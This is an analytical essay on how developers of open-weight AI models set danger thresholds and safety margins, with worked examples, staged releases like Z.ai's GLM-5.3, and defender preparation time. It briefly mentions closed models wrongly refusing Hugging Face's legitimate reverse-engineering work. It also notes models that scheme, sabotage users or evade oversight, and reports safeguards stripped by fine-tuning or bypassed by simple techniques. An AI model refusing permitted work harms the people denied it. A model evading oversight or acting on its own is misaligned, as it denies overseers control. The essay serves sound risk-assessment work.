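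AISI regards the lag as preparation time, in which defenders with access to the best closed models can find and fix weaknesses before misusers get similar abilities without safeguards. On this view, a release that shortens the lag from seven months to four gives defenders three months less to prepare. How much that matters depends on what they would have done with the time. It matters little to a company that installs updates within days, or to a hospital that replaces its systems every few years and would not have been ready after seven months either.

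### What trials with novices can compare

In biology, a common baseline is what a novice can do with the internet alone. Kapoor and colleagues cite two 2024 studies that found language models gave people no significant advantage over the internet in finding the information needed for a biological attack. They add that information may not be the main obstacle, since an attacker also has to do the laboratory work.

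In a randomised trial published in February 2026, Hong and colleagues gave 153 novices either AI models from mid-2025 or only the internet and had them attempt a series of laboratory tasks. Of those with AI, 5.2% completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6% of those without it.

Those percentages correspond to four and five people. With so few successes, the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from roughly 9 points in favour of the internet to 6 points in favour of AI. The trial is good evidence that the AI of mid-2025 did not turn most novices into competent laboratory workers. It can't rule out that AI nearly doubled a small chance of success, and even a small chance may matter when the act is very harmful.

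The result is also dated. CAISI assessed GLM-5.2 as about as capable overall as a closed model from December 2025, so people can now download something stronger than what the novices used. A developer needs to know what its own release adds to the open-weight models people already have, but a comparison with the internet measures what AI adds in total.

A trial to answer that question would give one group the best existing open-weight model and another group the new one, with both models fine-tuned to the same standard. It would need about 320 people in each group, roughly four times as many as Hong and colleagues had, to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling from 6.6% to 13.2%. New open-weight models appear every few weeks, so the baseline would probably change before the trial finished.

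## Setting the threshold: what developers have done

Developers have released open models without trials of that kind. Each had to choose a level of danger that its model must stay below, decide which version of the model to measure, and judge how much room to leave for later gains. OpenAI and Meta check whether the model reaches a fixed level of danger. Thinking Machines, an American start-up, asked mainly whether its model would add to the danger from models that people could already download. Concordia AI and Z.AI recommend both checks, and argue that the limit should be lower for an open model than for a closed one.

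### OpenAI: the same line, a harder test

OpenAI held gpt-oss to the same "High" level it uses for closed models but made the test harder. Wallace and colleagues measured the model after worst-case fine-tuning, so the score already included much of what an attacker could gain immediately by removing refusals and training the model further.

If new scaffolds later push a model past the High threshold, its developer can still add safeguards only if the model is closed. Using the same threshold for closed and open models is therefore justified only if the developer also requires open models to stay some margin below it, and OpenAI disclosed no such margin for gpt-oss.

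### Meta: release allowed if safeguards hold

In April 2026, Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* replaced the company's first policy on dangerous capabilities, from February 2025. Under the old policy, Meta would not release a model that reached its "high" risk level and would stop developing one that reached "critical". The new policy allows release in the first case and continued development in the second once safeguards have reduced the risk to "moderate or lower".

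Meta also changed its main standard for what counts as dangerous. The standard used to be whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic attack (be an essential factor in it). It is now whether the model would "substantially contribute" to one (be a material factor). More models should therefore reach the high level, but reaching it no longer rules out a release.

This is a real loosening for closed models, because Meta can put filters and monitoring between the model and its users, but it may change little for open releases. Meta says it will test an open model's safeguards against attackers who can train the model further, and no published defence against fine-tuning has reliably withstood them. If Meta applies this standard strictly, it can't publish the weights of a model that rates high when tested without safeguards.

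The framework also requires more testing before an open release. Meta trains the model in the dangerous field to estimate an upper bound on its ability, gives it a scaffold built for the task, and lets it work until its performance levels off or it runs out of context. Staff read the records of its attempts to look for failures that an attacker could easily fix. Meta tries to account for the tools and scaffolds "in the current ecosystem", but doesn't state any allowance for later ones. It reviews the framework at least once a year, looking 12 months ahead each time, but a review can't change weights that people have already downloaded.

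Meta sets a numerical threshold for cybersecurity and first tests models on simple capture-the-flag challenges. If a model solves fewer than 75% of the challenges in every category within ten attempts, Meta rates it moderate or lower and doesn't have to test it further. A model that reaches 75% in any category is rated high until it has taken harder tests. It keeps that rating only if it can, for example, break into a simulated corporate network from start to finish without setting off standard defences, or produce a working exploit for a critical flaw in popular software.

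The gap in difficulty between the simple and harder challenges acts as a margin, probably a generous one, but Meta doesn't express it in compute or years. The 75% figure is also sensitive to the number of attempts. Under the formula that Wallace and colleagues used for repeated attempts, with α at 0.5 and all challenges equally hard, a model at 75% after ten attempts would reach about 99% after 100. To stay below 75% after 100 attempts, it would have to score under about 35% after ten, or under 13% if the attempts are independent. Real sets of challenges include some that a model can't solve at all, so the rise would be smaller. For open releases, Meta could make the 100 attempts itself instead of estimating the result.

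Meta's baseline is less clear. Its framework covers only outcomes that people could not already bring about without general-purpose AI, and several of the cyber scenarios compare an attack's cost with what it would be "absent Frontier AI". By that standard, a model can be at the high level even if a rival is equally dangerous, so the threshold doesn't rise with each release. But Meta also plans trials with people, in which the comparison group may use existing AI models. Such a trial could show no effect for a model that exceeds the threshold by the first standard, and Meta doesn't say which comparison it would use to decide the model's level.

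### Meta's closed and open models in practice

Meta released Muse Spark in 2026 but, unlike with its Llama models, did not release the weights. *Life After Llama* criticized this change. In July, Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026) stated that Meta could not rule out that version 1.1, without safeguards, reached the high level in cybersecurity and in chemistry and biology. This finding matters for any later open release, because Meta released the model only after judging that several layers of safeguards had reduced the risk to moderate or lower.

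Ratings of this kind depend on how people access the model. Meta's *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety and Preparedness Report* gives another variant the same rating for use as a chat interface inside the Meta AI product. That variant scored 95.4% on BioTIER, which tests whether a model refuses requests that could help someone develop biological weapons. Meta's framework lists 80% on that test, and 40% when testers use a typical set of attacks, as an example of acceptable scores. Neither figure would be much use for a model with public weights, since anyone can train the refusals away.

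In August, Meta promised to publish the weights of Muse Spark 1.2 "in the next few weeks", according to Ars Technica's *With new open models, Meta pitches another reboot* (2026). Meta had not released them when it launched version 1.3. It still planned to do so, but had not decided whether to release the weights of 1.3, The Next Web's *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic* reported.

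Publishing the weights of version 1.2 would be a hard test of the framework. Unless version 1.2 is less capable than 1.1 in the dangerous fields, Meta would need either better evidence that the model stays below the "high" risk threshold without safeguards, or safeguards that survive fine-tuning. Better evidence is possible, because the "cannot rule out" finding may reflect weak tests as much as a strong model. Meta has committed to updating a model's safety report when the model moves from closed to open release, so outsiders should be able to see which argument Meta uses.

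Meta did publish the weights of a smaller model, the 30-billion-parameter Muse Glimmer, on August 10. It was trained partly on the outputs of Muse Spark. Verdict reports that Meta says it evaluated Glimmer under the framework and assessed it for open release in all relevant categories. The launch post, Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026), lists two safety tests, neither of which measures a dangerous ability. One tests whether the model leaks private information, and the other whether it resists instructions hidden in the material an agent reads. Because the post is an announcement on a model-sharing site, Meta may have reported more elsewhere. It did so for the closed model in its *Muse Spark Safety and Preparedness Report*, which has separate parts on laboratory troubleshooting, hacking exercises, realistic attacks and loss of control.

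Glimmer's general scores suggest that it added little to what was available. It scored 76.0% on SWE-bench Verified, compared with 77.2% for the open-weight Qwen3.6-27B, and was 9 points behind Qwen on a test of command-line work. However, it is easy to modify. According to Hugging Face, one GPU with 80 GB of memory is enough for LoRA fine-tuning and eight are enough to fine-tune the whole model, so a skilled developer with a single server could do it. Developers setting a threshold for a model of this size should therefore assume that many more people will modify it than would modify a model that needs a cluster.

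### Thinking Machines: no material added risk

Thinking Machines released Inkling, its first model, on July 15, 2026. Inkling accepts text, images and audio, and has 975 billion parameters, of which 41 billion are active for each token. The company built it for customers to adapt (Axios, *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model*, 2026) and did not try to match the best closed models.

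Thinking Machines says in *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) that because Inkling and Inkling-Small are not the most capable models, it mainly asked whether publishing them would add material risk to what existing open-weight models pose. It also considered whether the models' ease of customisation, wide accessibility and ability to handle images and sound could make a harmful ability easier to use, even if the ability itself was no greater. This is a better test of marginal risk than comparing scores alone, because cost and convenience can determine how many people manage to misuse a model.

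The company used three kinds of evidence:

- Its own tests covered weapons and offensive cybersecurity, other direct misuse, and harmful prompts in 17 languages paired with harmless look-alikes. Both models did about as well or badly as other open-weight models.
- Four outside organisations tested Inkling before release. Scale AI looked for general misuse, Handshake AI for harm to vulnerable users, FAR.AI for dangerous abilities in cybersecurity and weapons, and Apollo Research for scheming, sabotage and awareness of being tested.
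- A fine-tuning study tried to bring out the worst the model could do.

Thinking Machines concluded that releasing Inkling was unlikely to add material risk. Its *Inkling Model Card* (2026) reports that testers used versions with refusals suppressed to estimate the model's underlying dangerous abilities, and that Inkling was well below the leading public models in abilities relevant to loss of control.

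Four outside testers are more than most open releases get. How well their work measures the risks of public weights depends on what they could do with the model. UK AISI points out that auditors who can only send inputs and read outputs can't assess the risks from changing the model, and it recommends full access with worst-case fine-tuning. Two of the four areas, general misuse and conversations with vulnerable users, also mainly concern how the released version behaves. That behavior matters for ordinary customers but hardly constrains someone who alters the weights.

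The published scores support the conclusion only indirectly. The card's safety scores come from FORTRESS and StrongREJECT, which test how a model responds to harmful requests. On general tests, Inkling mostly scored below GLM-5.2, for example 63.8% against 82.7% in command-line work and 29.7% against 40.1% on difficult expert questions without tools. A model that far behind another available model is unlikely to be far ahead of it in hacking. Inkling was also trained partly on data generated by open models such as Kimi K2.5, according to Axios, so some of the information in it was already public.

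The comparison is weakest for audio, because the card gives no audio scores for the five other open-weight models it lists. Readers therefore can't use it to tell whether Inkling's audio capabilities go beyond theirs. Simon Willison, a software developer who blogs about language models, found the card much shorter than he has come to expect from American AI labs.

Running Inkling at full precision takes at least 2 TB of graphics memory, which 16 Nvidia H200 chips can provide. A compressed version runs on eight. These requirements keep casual users from running it at home, but they can rent access from hosting companies. Thinking Machines also sells fine-tuning through its Tinker service.

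The decision was probably sound for Inkling, because better open models were already available and Kimi K3's weights followed twelve days later. In general, though, a marginal test like this needs an absolute limit alongside it. Thinking Machines says that failing to advance the frontier of dangerous abilities is not sufficient, but in its conclusion about Inkling it addresses added risk without stating how far the model is from an absolute limit.

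### Why an open model might need a lower line

The framework that Concordia AI and Z.AI published in 2026 contains the most developed argument for a separate threshold. Tse and colleagues adapted it from a general risk framework by Concordia AI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory. They searched the original for every rule that relies on the developer controlling who uses the model.

They judge a release on four dimensions:

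- The deployment environment is where and under what oversight people use the model. Public weights can end up anywhere, including inside critical systems, without the developer knowing.
- The threat source is whoever or whatever could cause the harm. It includes deliberate misusers, but also operator error and odd behaviour that appears after community fine-tuning.
- The enabling capability is the ability that makes a harmful act possible. Tse and colleagues pay most attention to bottlenecks, abilities without which the whole attack fails, and assess what a well-resourced actor could extract through fine-tuning.
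- Societal resilience is how well a society can withstand and recover from the harm, for example because companies that make DNA to order screen what customers ask for.

A release crosses the threshold when the first three together exceed what the fourth can absorb. Publishing the weights widens the range of environments and increases the number of possible misusers, without changing the model's ability. An ability that is tolerable behind a company's controls can therefore be too dangerous in an open model, so Tse and colleagues set the threshold for open models at a lower tested ability.

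They don't say how much lower. A rough calculation shows that the answer would depend on what share of misuse attempts a closed model's provider stops and how many more attempts public weights attract. Suppose, with invented numbers, that people try to misuse a closed model 1,000 times a year, the provider stops 95% of them, and each of the remaining 50 attempts has a 2% chance of success. That gives one expected success a year. With public weights, nobody stops the other 950. To keep the expected number at one, the chance of success has to fall to 0.1%, a twentieth of what it was. If public weights also double the number of attempts, it has to fall to a fortieth.

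How much less capable the model must then be depends on how steeply the chance of success rises with capability. If ten times the effective compute makes success ten times as likely, the threshold has to drop by 1.3 orders of magnitude of effective compute in the first case and 1.6 in the second. If it makes success 100 times as likely, the threshold has to drop by only half as many orders of magnitude. The better a company's controls on its closed models work, the further it has to lower the threshold when it gives those controls up.

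A developer could count the gain from fine-tuning twice. Tse and colleagues compare a closed model as its provider deploys it with an open model as its developer releases it, before anyone has fine-tuned it. If the line is 60 points and fine-tuning adds 12, the released version must score below 48. A developer that has already measured the fine-tuned version, as OpenAI did, should compare that score with 60, because it already includes the 12 points. The reduction for lost controls and extra misusers still applies, but OpenAI's method doesn't include it.

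Resilience is the hardest of the four to use. Tse and colleagues write that the same ability can be above or below the threshold depending on the society that receives it. But a developer can't publish weights only for well-defended societies, so a cautious one would have to consider the least prepared places where the model could do serious damage. Tse and colleagues also suggest that thresholds might rise over time as communities find and fix problems in open models. Raising a threshold is safe enough if the defences are working, but a developer that raises it in the hope of future defences is relying on others to protect against a release it can't undo.

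### Three zones, and the trouble with the middle one

Tse and colleagues turn the overall judgement into one of three zones.

| Zone | When it applies | What the developer does |
|---|---|---|
| Green | The risk is broadly acceptable, both for the model itself and for versions that others may strip or fine-tune | Publishes the weights with normal documentation and follows what happens |
| Yellow | The risk is tolerable only with safeguards by the developer and by the sites that host the model | Restricts access or widens it in stages |
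| Red | The model crosses a red line | Suspends or postpones the release |

A capability margin would belong in the green zone, because that zone covers modified versions that don't exist yet. But Tse and colleagues set no date or budget for those modifications, so two developers could disagree about whether the same model is green simply because one is thinking of next month and the other of 2030.

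The yellow zone differs most between closed and open models. A developer can manage a closed yellow model by checking users' identities, filtering requests and monitoring use. Once the weights are public, the developer's remaining safeguards are mostly safety training, which others can undo. A model can therefore stay yellow only while access to it is restricted. Before publishing the weights in full, the developer should be able to show that the model has become green, either because new tests found less danger or because defences have improved. Tse and colleagues add that estimates of the remaining risk are more uncertain for open models, and ask developers to report that uncertainty.

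They also want developers to test again whenever the training data, post-training methods, tools or planned form of release change materially. That would stop a developer from using a safety report written for a chat product to justify publishing weights.

### Leaving out loss of control

The framework does not analyse the risk of loss of control because Tse and colleagues see no substantial evidence that publishing weights makes this risk worse than a closed release does. They say they will add it if such evidence appears.

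Meta takes a similar view of the evidence but draws the opposite conclusion. It says that loss of control may be about equally likely with any kind of deployment, including use inside the company, so it tests for it in all of its most advanced models. This approach seems better for deciding whether to release a model. A developer that considers only whether openness makes a danger worse could miss a danger that open and closed models share, even one serious enough to make the model too dangerous to publish.

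Tse and colleagues' own argument about lost controls also applies to models that turn out to sabotage their users' work or evade oversight. A company can shut down or monitor a closed model that does this, but with public weights, every user has to do that for themselves. But outside researchers can study an open model's inner workings and may find such problems sooner. It isn't obvious which effect is larger, which is a reason to keep the risk in the assessment.

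The omission is only partial. The red lines that Tse and colleagues adopt from the general framework include some for loss of control, so a model could still land in the red zone because of it. But a developer that follows only the open-weight framework gets little help in noticing if that happens.

### Moonshot, DeepSeek, Google and Mistral

It is unclear what threshold Moonshot applied to Kimi K3, DeepSeek to V4, Google to its open Gemma models or Mistral to Large 4, and whether any of them left a margin for later capability gains. Their safety documents may answer this, so the gap in this comparison doesn't show that they had no threshold.

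Outside tests can't replace a threshold set by the developer. The British and American testing institutes measured Kimi K3's cyber abilities before Moonshot released the weights. Forkast reports that it scored 32% on ExploitBench, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2 and about 76% for the best American closed models. It completed none of 41 tasks that required running code of the attacker's choice on a target, while the best American models completed 20. These results show how far Kimi K3 was behind the best American models in July, but not how far it was below a dangerous level or whether Moonshot would have held it back had the results been worse.

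### Does anyone state a number?

The developers and framework covered in detail above compare as follows.

| | Line | Version measured | Stated allowance for later gains | Compared with | Outside check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, gpt-oss | High, as for closed models | after worst-case fine-tuning | none | o3 and other open models | METR reviewed the method |
| Meta, 2026 framework | high risk level | fine-tuned, with current tools | none | mainly a world without frontier AI | experts, where Meta finds it appropriate |
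| Thinking Machines, Inkling | no material added risk | released, refusal-suppressed and fine-tuned versions | none | other open models | four organisations |
| Concordia AI and Z.AI | lower than for closed models | what a well-resourced actor could extract | a lower line, no figure | existing tools and closed models | third-party audit for the most capable models |

None of these developers appears to give a numerical margin for open releases. Meta's 75% threshold comes closest, but Meta applies it to closed models too, and uses it to decide when harder tests are needed. Tse and colleagues write that nobody has yet worked out thresholds specific to open-weight models.

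The safety policies of the wider industry are no more exact. Stelling and colleagues scored twelve of them on 65 criteria borrowed from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Total scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. The median was 17% for risk analysis and evaluation, which includes deciding how much risk to accept and turning that into measurable thresholds. A company that matched the best score on every criterion in this area would have reached only 39%, the lowest such maximum of the four areas they examined.

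These scores measure the companies' written policies, and a company may do more in practice. They also mostly concern policies for closed models, where vagueness about later gains does less damage. Stelling and colleagues note that better scaffolds or new kinds of attack may call for new safeguards even if the model hasn't changed. If the developer of an open model doesn't state in its policy how much it allows for such changes, outsiders have nothing to check.

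### Numbers or overall judgement?

The strongest reason to state the margin as a number is that others can see when it changes. Stelling and colleagues found that some companies had weakened their commitments without clear justification, and that several measured risk relative to competitors, which could lead them all to lower their standards together. If a developer says its open models must stay a factor of 100 in effective compute below the threshold, and later publishes one that is only a factor of 30 below, anyone can ask why. Nobody could tell whether the standard had changed if the developer had said only that it weighs all relevant factors. Meta's framework includes a log of its changes, which helps, but without a figure in the standard, the log can only record changes in wording.

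Setting a numerical threshold before the tests also protects a company against its own bias. By the time the results arrive, it has spent a great deal on the model and announced a release date, so an overall judgement made then will tend to favour release.

The case for judgement is that any numerical threshold set today would rest on weak measurements. The effective compute scale works only where scores rise steadily with training, and the tests stand in for real attacks that nobody wants to carry out. A model might also stay below every individual limit and still be dangerous because several moderate abilities work well together, a danger an experienced reviewer could notice. Meta says it has no fixed set of tests because the science is young and its models keep changing. A test score also loses its meaning once training teams aim for it, so Meta withholds some of its tests from them.

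*When is it important that open-weight models aren't released* tries to weigh the expected harm of releasing the weights of a model at one level of ability against the benefits. To outweigh the harm, the benefits would have to raise GDP by around 0.1% to 1% compared with releasing the same model without its weights, leaving aside any reduction in other risks. This range is wide, and it assumes that keeping the weights private removes most of the risk. It is still precise enough to decide against releasing the weights if the expected benefits are well below 0.1%, and it gives people who disagree a specific figure to dispute.

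A developer could combine the two approaches. It could publish its margin before testing, with a range of error, an attacker budget and an end date. Reviewers could then hold a model back for any reason they found convincing, but they would have to publish their reasons for approving one that missed the margin. They could still use their judgement to respond to risks the margin doesn't measure, but it would be harder to use judgement as an excuse for releasing a model.

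The law may discourage companies from stating a margin voluntarily. Stelling and colleagues note that California's SB-53 allows fines of up to $1 million each time a large developer violates its own safety policy, though it is unclear what counts as a violation. Stating a margin makes a violation easier to prove, so a company that does so risks much more than a competitor that promises to use its judgement. A regulator could remove that disadvantage by requiring every developer that publishes weights to state a margin, even if each is free to choose its own figure.

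## Choosing how to release, and acting when the margin is overtaken

A developer that has a threshold and an estimate for each allowance can add up the allowances and decide how to release the model. In an invented example, an open-weight model has a threshold of 75 points on a set of realistic hacking tasks. Before testing, the developer claims that the model will stay below 75 for three years, even if a professional team spends up to $1 million a year trying to raise its score and publishes the results.

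| Step | Points added | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Model as released | | 52 |
| Worst-case fine-tuning | 8 | 60 |
| Better scaffolds, now and over three years | 8 | 68 |
| Measurement error | 6 | 74 |

The developer subtracts nothing for tamper resistance, because its safeguards would not survive the assumed budget. One point remains.

Suppose the developer's own search found 2 of the 8 scaffold points, and the other 6 allow for three years of later gains at 2 points a year. The remaining point then covers another six months, so the total reaches the threshold of 75 after three and a half years. Suppose also that the 6 points allowed for error equal two standard errors of 3 points each. The best estimate for the end of the third year is 68, which is 2.3 standard errors below the threshold. If the errors follow a bell curve, the chance that the model crosses the threshold within three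 years is about 1%.

### What a few points change

The next table changes one estimate at a time.

| Change | Total | Points left | Total reaches 75 after | Chance of crossing within three years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74 | 1 | 3.5 years | 1% |
| Fine-tuning adds 11, not 8 | 77 | −2 | 2 years | 9% |
| Later scaffolds add 3 a year, not 2 | 77 | −2 | 2.3 years | 9% |
| Standard error is 4, not 3 | 76 | −1 | 2.5 years | 4% |
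| Standard error is 2, not 3 | 72 | 3 | 4.5 years | under 0.1% |
| Fine-tuning adds 5, not 8 | 71 | 4 | 5 years | under 0.1% |

If fine-tuning adds three points more than expected, the chance of crossing rises from one in a hundred to one in eleven, and the developer can no longer make its claim. The percentages assume thin tails, so they are better for comparing rows than for judging a single row.

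An unearned credit for tamper resistance would hide such bad news. With a credit of 5 points, the developer would report a total of 69. If fine-tuning then turned out to add 11 points, the developer would seem to have 3 points left when it was actually 2 points over.

The baseline can also reverse the decision. If other open-weight models will cross the threshold in 18 months and the developer only wants to avoid bringing the danger forward, it needs to allow only 3 points for later scaffolds instead of 6. The total is then 74, even if fine-tuning adds 11 points. The developer should choose the period before it sees the scores, or it will be tempted to pick one that permits the release.

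The developer in the original example has one point left, so its own rule allows it to publish. But publication is irreversible, so better information is worth more than usual when the result is this close. If better tests halved the error allowance to 3 and the other estimates stayed the same, the developer would have 4 points left.

Waiting helps only if the tests get better, the defences improve or other models catch up. If the claim still ends on the same date, waiting six months reduces the margin needed for later scaffolds by one point, but new scaffolds will have raised the measured score by the same amount.

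### The choices

The developer has several options between publishing now and never publishing.

| Choice | What it preserves of openness | What it protects |
|---|---|---|
| Publish the weights | Private use, modification and study of the model's internals | Nothing beyond the margin |
| Delay publication | The same, later | Time for more tests and for defenders to prepare |
| Publish a smaller model | The same, with less ability | The larger model's extra ability |
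| Offer hosted fine-tuning | Customers can adapt the model, but not run it privately | The developer can check training data, watch use and close accounts |
| Admit vetted users first | Deep access for chosen researchers and defenders | Keeps most misusers out |
| Keep the model closed | Use through the developer's service | The developer can monitor use and withdraw the model |

A smaller version of the invented model might score 44 as released. If it gained the same 22 points from the three allowances, it would finish at 66, with 9 points left. The developer would have to measure those gains again, because a smaller model may respond differently to training and scaffolds, and more people can afford to modify it. Z.ai made a similar choice in August 2026. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that it published the weights of GLM-5.3 Flash, which has 320 billion parameters, while those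 of the full 753-billion-parameter model were still on hold.

Hosted fine-tuning gives most business customers what they want from open weights, but it excludes anyone whose data can't leave their own machines, including some defenders. noze's *GLM-5.3* makes this point about companies that want to check confidential code but can't send it to an outside service. The protection hosting offers also depends on how well the developer screens the training data.

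Vetted users can use the model through the developer's service or download the weights. Downloading lets them study the model's internals, but a single leaked copy has the same effect as publishing the weights.

Thinking Machines plans to combine these options. At each stage it would choose the most open one that the evidence supports, using monitored access, hosted fine-tuning and access for vetted defenders, and use what it learns from each release to plan the next. A model it holds back today could become publishable later if defences have improved. The company acknowledges that defenders need capable models to build those defences, but that every widening of access also lets in more people who might misuse the models. The stages also have to follow one another quickly enough that what defenders learn is still useful.

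Such a plan works best if the developer says in advance what evidence would justify moving to the next stage. For the invented release, the developer could publish the smaller model now and offer the larger one through a monitored service, with fine-tuning for customers and fewer refusals for vetted security teams. It would spend six months running more realistic tests. If the total, with the smaller error allowance, left at least 3 points, it would publish the full weights. If not, it would say so and keep the service running.

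### How Z.ai staged GLM-5.3

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on August 14 and said it would hold back the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its safety controls. It presented the model as a help to defenders, writing in a statement on X quoted by Axios that "an open world cannot have only open attack surfaces" and must also have "an open shield". It gave selected security partners access in controlled environments and offered to scan the code of open-source projects. In the same statement, Z.ai conceded that it could not control how people used or modified the model once the weights were public.

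Tse and colleagues, whose framework Z.ai co-wrote, describe a release in three stages. Vetted partners tested the model first, then Z.ai offered wider access through its own service, and it released the weights once the safety evaluations and release preparations were complete.

The second stage began quickly. Subscriptions that included the model started at $18 a month before the weights were released, and noze describes the model as available through Z.ai's service by August 18. The staging delayed misusers' access to the weights by two weeks, but to the hosted model by a few days at most. Z.ai could still have watched for misuse and closed accounts while the weights were on hold.

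Neither Z.ai's quoted statement nor the account by Tse and colleagues mentions a result that would have stopped publication. Z.ai gave the length of the delay at the outset, so the delay looks more like a schedule than a test, though the company could have extended it. The *GLM-5.3* model card lists 16 benchmarks, none of which tests the model's safeguards.

Outsiders tested the model once the weights were public. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that simple techniques got past its safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time, while the same techniques failed against Anthropic's models with safeguards. The researchers work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai and keeps its models closed. The bypass rates also matter less once the weights are public.

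Their results on ability matter more. The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* reports that GLM-5.3 produced a working attack on a software flaw in 12% of attempts, compared with 14% for Anthropic's restricted Mythos model. GLM-5.2 had failed all of Irregular's long attack scenarios, but GLM-5.3 completed three of 13 at least once. Irregular and Anthropic used different tests, so their results lend each other some support.

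Two weeks of safety training could hardly have reduced those abilities, and outsiders can undo such training. The delay could therefore reduce the danger mainly by giving defenders time.

### Delay helps only if defenders use it

Helen Toner, a policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, calls the time between an ability's first demonstration and its becoming widely accessible an "adaptation buffer" in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025). She considers making good use of these buffers more realistic and less authoritarian than trying to stop the spread of AI abilities. The Cognitive Revolution's interview with her, *Helen Toner*, summarises the purpose as building resilience against misuse. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) similarly treats adaptation as a crucial complement to measures that change what AI systems can do.

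On this view, a delay has no value of its own. Let *R* be the date when misusers get the ability, *s* the date when defenders start to prepare, and *D* the time they need. The period of exposure is

*s* + *D* − *R*,

or zero if defenders are ready before *R*. Suppose that they need eight months, start as soon as someone demonstrates the ability, and misusers get it five months later. The exposure lasts three months, and a two-week delay cuts it to two and a half. If defenders start only when the weights appear, *s* equals *R* and they are exposed for eight months whether or not the developer delays. A developer that delays a release therefore needs to tell defenders what is coming, and preferably give them the model to work with.

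Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026 and limited it to trusted defenders, who found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software, according to Fasano and colleagues. GLM-5.3's weights came out less than five months later. The defenders had a head start, but a vulnerability remains dangerous until the software's maker fixes it and users install the fix.

Z.ai's public register of flaws suggests how long that can take. On August 18 it listed 2,436 findings, according to noze, of which 53 were public and 2,383 were still under embargo, with the finders keeping the details secret. An embargoed flaw may already have a fix, so the register doesn't measure how many remained open. But software makers commonly get about 90 days to fix a flaw before its finder publishes it. Two weeks is enough to report a flaw, and perhaps to fix an urgent one, but seldom enough to protect everyone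 who uses the program.

The delay may also fail to lengthen the buffer. Özcan and colleagues point out that one company can freely publish the kind of model that another considers too dangerous to release. A developer acting alone gains only the time until a rival publishes an equivalent. UK AISI found that open-weight models trailed closed ones by four to seven months on cyber tasks. That is roughly the most time a developer at the frontier can gain by waiting, unless several developers wait together.

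The formula fits cyber defence best, because software makers can fix the flaws that a model finds. A two-week delay does very little in biology, because nobody can patch the human body and defenders need time for slower work, such as getting companies that make DNA to screen orders.

### Do open weights help defenders more?

In July 2026, more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA, signed a letter urging policymakers not to prohibit open weights. The signatories, quoted in CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, accept that the risks are "real and distinct". But they argue that if attackers use advanced AI, defenders need models of similar ability to detect, simulate and respond to attacks. They also argue that open models let more people find and fix vulnerabilities.

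An incident that month supports them. Hugging Face tried to use leading closed models to investigate a break-in by OpenAI's agents, but the models' safeguards wrongly classified its reverse-engineering as an attack and blocked it. Hugging Face used open-weight models instead, including GLM-5.2. A closed provider can give vetted defenders access, but a company under attack may not have time to apply, and a small hospital may never have heard of the scheme. Thinking Machines also argues that without strong open models, the expertise to train and govern AI could end up in a few companies.

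Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied within days. He disputed the claim that open weights make safeguards easier to develop, writing, "It seems at least as likely to me that the opposite will be true."

The best evidence for his view is that a provider can see how people use its model. Anthropic discovered that people had used Claude in ways that could support the development of biological weapons. It banned and reported the accounts, then used what it had learned to improve its safeguards. The developer of an open-weight model would probably never have known about such use. The limited release of Mythos Preview also shows that a provider can help many defenders without giving attackers the same model.

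In a related warning about GLM-5.3, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said that open-weight models with near-leading cyber skills would likely "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* countered that the alarm might exceed the threat, since Kimi K3 had failed to run an attacker's code in any of 41 test tasks. GLM-5.3's later results make Kimi K3's failure less reassuring. Axios also reports that attackers had already used open-source AI agents in an automated attack on Taiwan's government.

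The two sides disagree less about a single release than it seems. The letter opposes a general ban, so a company that signed it could still hold back one model that is a point below a threshold. Amodei's argument about monitoring hardly matters for a model too weak for anyone to do much harm with. The two sides conflict over models near the threshold, where whether to release depends on whether attackers or defenders gain more from the same ability and on how many defenders a vetting scheme can reach.

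The companies' case is strongest in cybersecurity, where defenders can run the model on their own code and fix the flaws they find. It is much weaker in biology, because helping a novice make a pathogen may take only a capable model, while protecting people from it takes vaccines, screening and hospitals. A developer could reasonably accept a smaller margin in cybersecurity than in biology, provided defenders get the model in time to use it.

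### Testing again after release

After publishing the weights, the developer should keep testing them with newer fine-tuning methods and scaffolds. In the invented example, the developer measures a best score of 62 on release day and expects it to rise by 2 points a year.

It should also decide in advance which score would trigger a public warning. Defenders need time to act, so the trigger has to be below the threshold by more than the error allowance:

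trigger = threshold − error − (yearly gain × years defenders need).

If defenders need a year, the trigger is 75 − 6 − 2, or 67, and the developer expects to reach it after two and a half years. Suppose a test after six months gives 65 instead of the expected 63. The score has risen 3 points in half a year, or 6 a year, so the trigger falls to 75 − 6 − 6, or 63. The score is already above that, so the developer should warn people as soon as a repeat test confirms that the rise was not noise. If the faster rate continued and the developer kept the trigger at 67, it would wait four more months and leave defenders only four months to prepare.

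A developer can get some of this information from its own next model. GLM-5.2's weights were public from mid-June. GLM-5.3 uses the same base model, and Z.ai attributes all of its improvement over GLM-5.2 to further training.

| Z.ai's cyber tests | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 |
|---|---|---|
| CyberGym (finding known flaws) | 77.2% | 84.5% |
| ExploitBench (building exploits) | 24.4% | 54.4% |
| ExploitGym (exploits within six hours, out of 869 tasks) | 39 | 130 |

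The two announcements were about two months apart. Z.ai wrote that the cyber ability "developed faster than we expected", although it had deliberately trained the model to find flaws. 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026) reports that Japan's AI Safety Institute also found GLM-5.3 more than twice as good as its predecessor at developing attack code.

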